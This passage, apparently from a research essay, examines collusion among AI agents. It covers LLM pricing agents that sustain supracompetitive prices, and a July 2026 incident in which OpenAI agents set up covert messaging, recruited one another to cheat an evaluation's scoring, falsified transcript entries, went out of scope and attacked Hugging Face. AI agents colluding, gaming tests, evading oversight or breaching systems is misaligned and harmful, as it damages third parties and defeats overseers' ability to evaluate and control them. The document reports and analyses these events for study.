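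In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested nine models in markets with two or three sellers. At least one model kept its prices above the Nash level in both market sizes. Sellers can also avoid competition without agreeing on a price. *Institutional AI* describes an experiment in which firms run by language models divided up a market by specialising in different products. The firms had a lasting memory but no direct communication.

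Most of these studies use identical or nearly identical agents, but collusion may be harder to sustain when agents differ. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that collusion weakens when agents differ in patience. With the standard payoffs, for example, a seller with a δ of 0.4 is below the grim-trigger threshold of ½, so it undercuts its rival however patient the rival is.

Real sellers differ in more than patience, so the laboratory results may overstate the danger. But pricing by software is already common on Amazon Marketplace, and Delta Air Lines has announced that it uses generative AI to set some domestic fares. Buyers are beginning to use agents too. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) cites a blueprint from Anthropic for building both shopping and merchant agents. Shopping agents create another route to collusion. *Institutional AI*, citing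 work by Affonso, reports that a platform and its sellers can separately learn strategies that together exploit these agents' biases, so shoppers lose out even though no two sellers have coordinated their prices.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

The July 2026 incident involved far more agents than a pricing duopoly, and they could communicate with each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the most detailed account of how they behaved as a group. METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records.

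On 8 July OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises. Each agent was meant to work alone, but some discovered that they could leave messages for one another. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. Around 95 per cent of those in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

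Many of the exercises were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 exercises had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the exercises that the agents discussed. Stuck agents began looking for a way to cheat that would work on any exercise, which led to the attack. The attack gained them nothing. Many already had answers that would have passed, but they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found them.

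The agents divided up the work, often delegating parts of their assignments to others. One coordinator sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. The agents also developed rules for asking others to wait and for vetoing a plan, with mixed success. One agent allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto before going ahead. After a case of mistaken identity, at least 19 agents published cryptographic keys so that others could check who had written a message. Reputation systems need something similar, because an agent's record is of little use if others can write under its name.

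Some agents also ended their own runs, or risked failing their exercise, to obtain information for others. For example, several arranged that after they submitted their answers, an automatic message would reveal how the scoring worked, though by then they had stopped running and couldn't use the information. Recruiters looked for agents that were close to the end of their budgets and pressed them to volunteer.

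### Shared goals, similarity or imitation

Duclaux and colleagues write that this collaboration appeared "individually irrational", and suggest that program equilibrium under partial transparency might help explain such behaviour. Shared goals are a simpler explanation for much of it. An agent with an impossible exercise had the same goal as hundreds of others, which was to find a general method of cheating, and it had little to lose.

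Suppose an agent thinks it has a 5 per cent chance of passing, and that an experiment which ends its run would raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. By volunteering, the agent loses 0.05 expected passes and the others gain 3 in total. With the empathy parameter λ from the active-inference model, the agent should volunteer if 3λ exceeds 0.05(1 − λ), which is true when λ is above about 0.016. An agent certain to fail would lose nothing by volunteering, even if it were completely selfish.

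Some of the agents' written reasoning fits this calculation. One agent agreed to stop early after deciding its prospects were probably close to zero. The agent that had first proposed the automatic messages cancelled its own shortly before submitting, because it thought the experiment was more likely to spoil its result than improve it.

Repeated play explains the sacrifices less well. Agents near the end of their budgets had no later rounds in which others could repay them, yet recruiters sought them in particular. METR found only a few explicit exchanges of favours. It also noticed no agents free-riding on the others' work, though selfish players in a public goods game would be expected to free-ride.

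METR had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasons 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
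| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the exercise's target program | 25 |
| Helping peers, empowering the group, or reciprocity | 21 |

Similarity could have helped the agents cooperate in two ways. Agents running on the same model understood very short messages that would have puzzled an outsider, which made coordination easier. They might also have reasoned that copies of themselves would choose as they did, so that helping was a sign that others would help too, although this argument isn't among the reasons in the table. Alternatively, the agents may have cooperated because the same training had given them the same habits. Cooperation from habit, as in a free-energy equilibrium, doesn't require an agent to know anything about its partner. OpenAI's technical report states that the company had trained the research model to collaborate with other agents, and that serious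 forms of unauthorised communication became more frequent during one of the training runs that produced it.

The evidence of imitation is clearer. On 9 July one agent set up a personal mailbox that nobody used. Another agent had the same idea about five hours later, and others adopted its version. A third agent later inspected an existing mailbox and explicitly copied the design. Imitation also seems to have made agents less reluctant to break rules. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope, then continued partly because its peers were taking part. OpenAI lists the adoption of goals from other agents as one of four causes of the incident.

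The replicator equation still fits poorly, because agents couldn't see one another's scores, so they couldn't copy the highest scorers. The spread of mailboxes looks more like the conventions that emerged among Ashery and colleagues' paired agents. The best explanation probably combines a shared goal, which gave agents a reason to work together, with a trained habit of collaboration and some imitation.

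### What the records cannot settle

Over 90 per cent of the agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours joined the attack. They may have imitated one another, or hundreds of them may have responded independently to the same news. To tell the difference, researchers would need to show some agents the news without showing them that others had joined. METR couldn't run such a test on the research model because OpenAI had withdrawn it. The roughly 1,300 transcripts that METR examined came almost entirely from agents that had used the board, so they provide little evidence about the tens of thousands that hadn't.

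The evidence about motives consists largely of the agents' own words. METR did not have time to check the classification in the table closely, and it found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that it gave misleading answers. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained entries the agents had falsified, although all the examples METR found were small tests. OpenAI supplied the records and could remove confidential material from the published report. OpenAI describes the attack mainly as a search for solutions, while METR thinks most agents wanted to understand the scoring program, though it acknowledges that the two motives were often hard to separate.

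The petrol station study avoids some of these problems, because it uses prices instead of explanations and can compare stations that adopted the software with stations that didn't. But the software wasn't assigned to stations at random, and a market with public price records may not be typical.

Striking cases also attract more attention than ordinary ones. The Hugging Face attack became public because agents broke into another company. If agents find a way to communicate but do no harm, or don't cooperate at all, nobody may investigate. The incident therefore shows that large-scale cooperation of this kind is possible, but not how often it occurs when agents can communicate.

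The agents at OpenAI mostly ran on one model and read the same messages, so the 700 attackers are close to a single case for estimating how other models would behave. In the simulated arithmetic markets, Pilgrim and colleagues likewise counted each run as one observation, because agents within a run descended from one another and behaved alike. In the market that charged for tokens, the whole final population came from a single founder in eight of ten runs.
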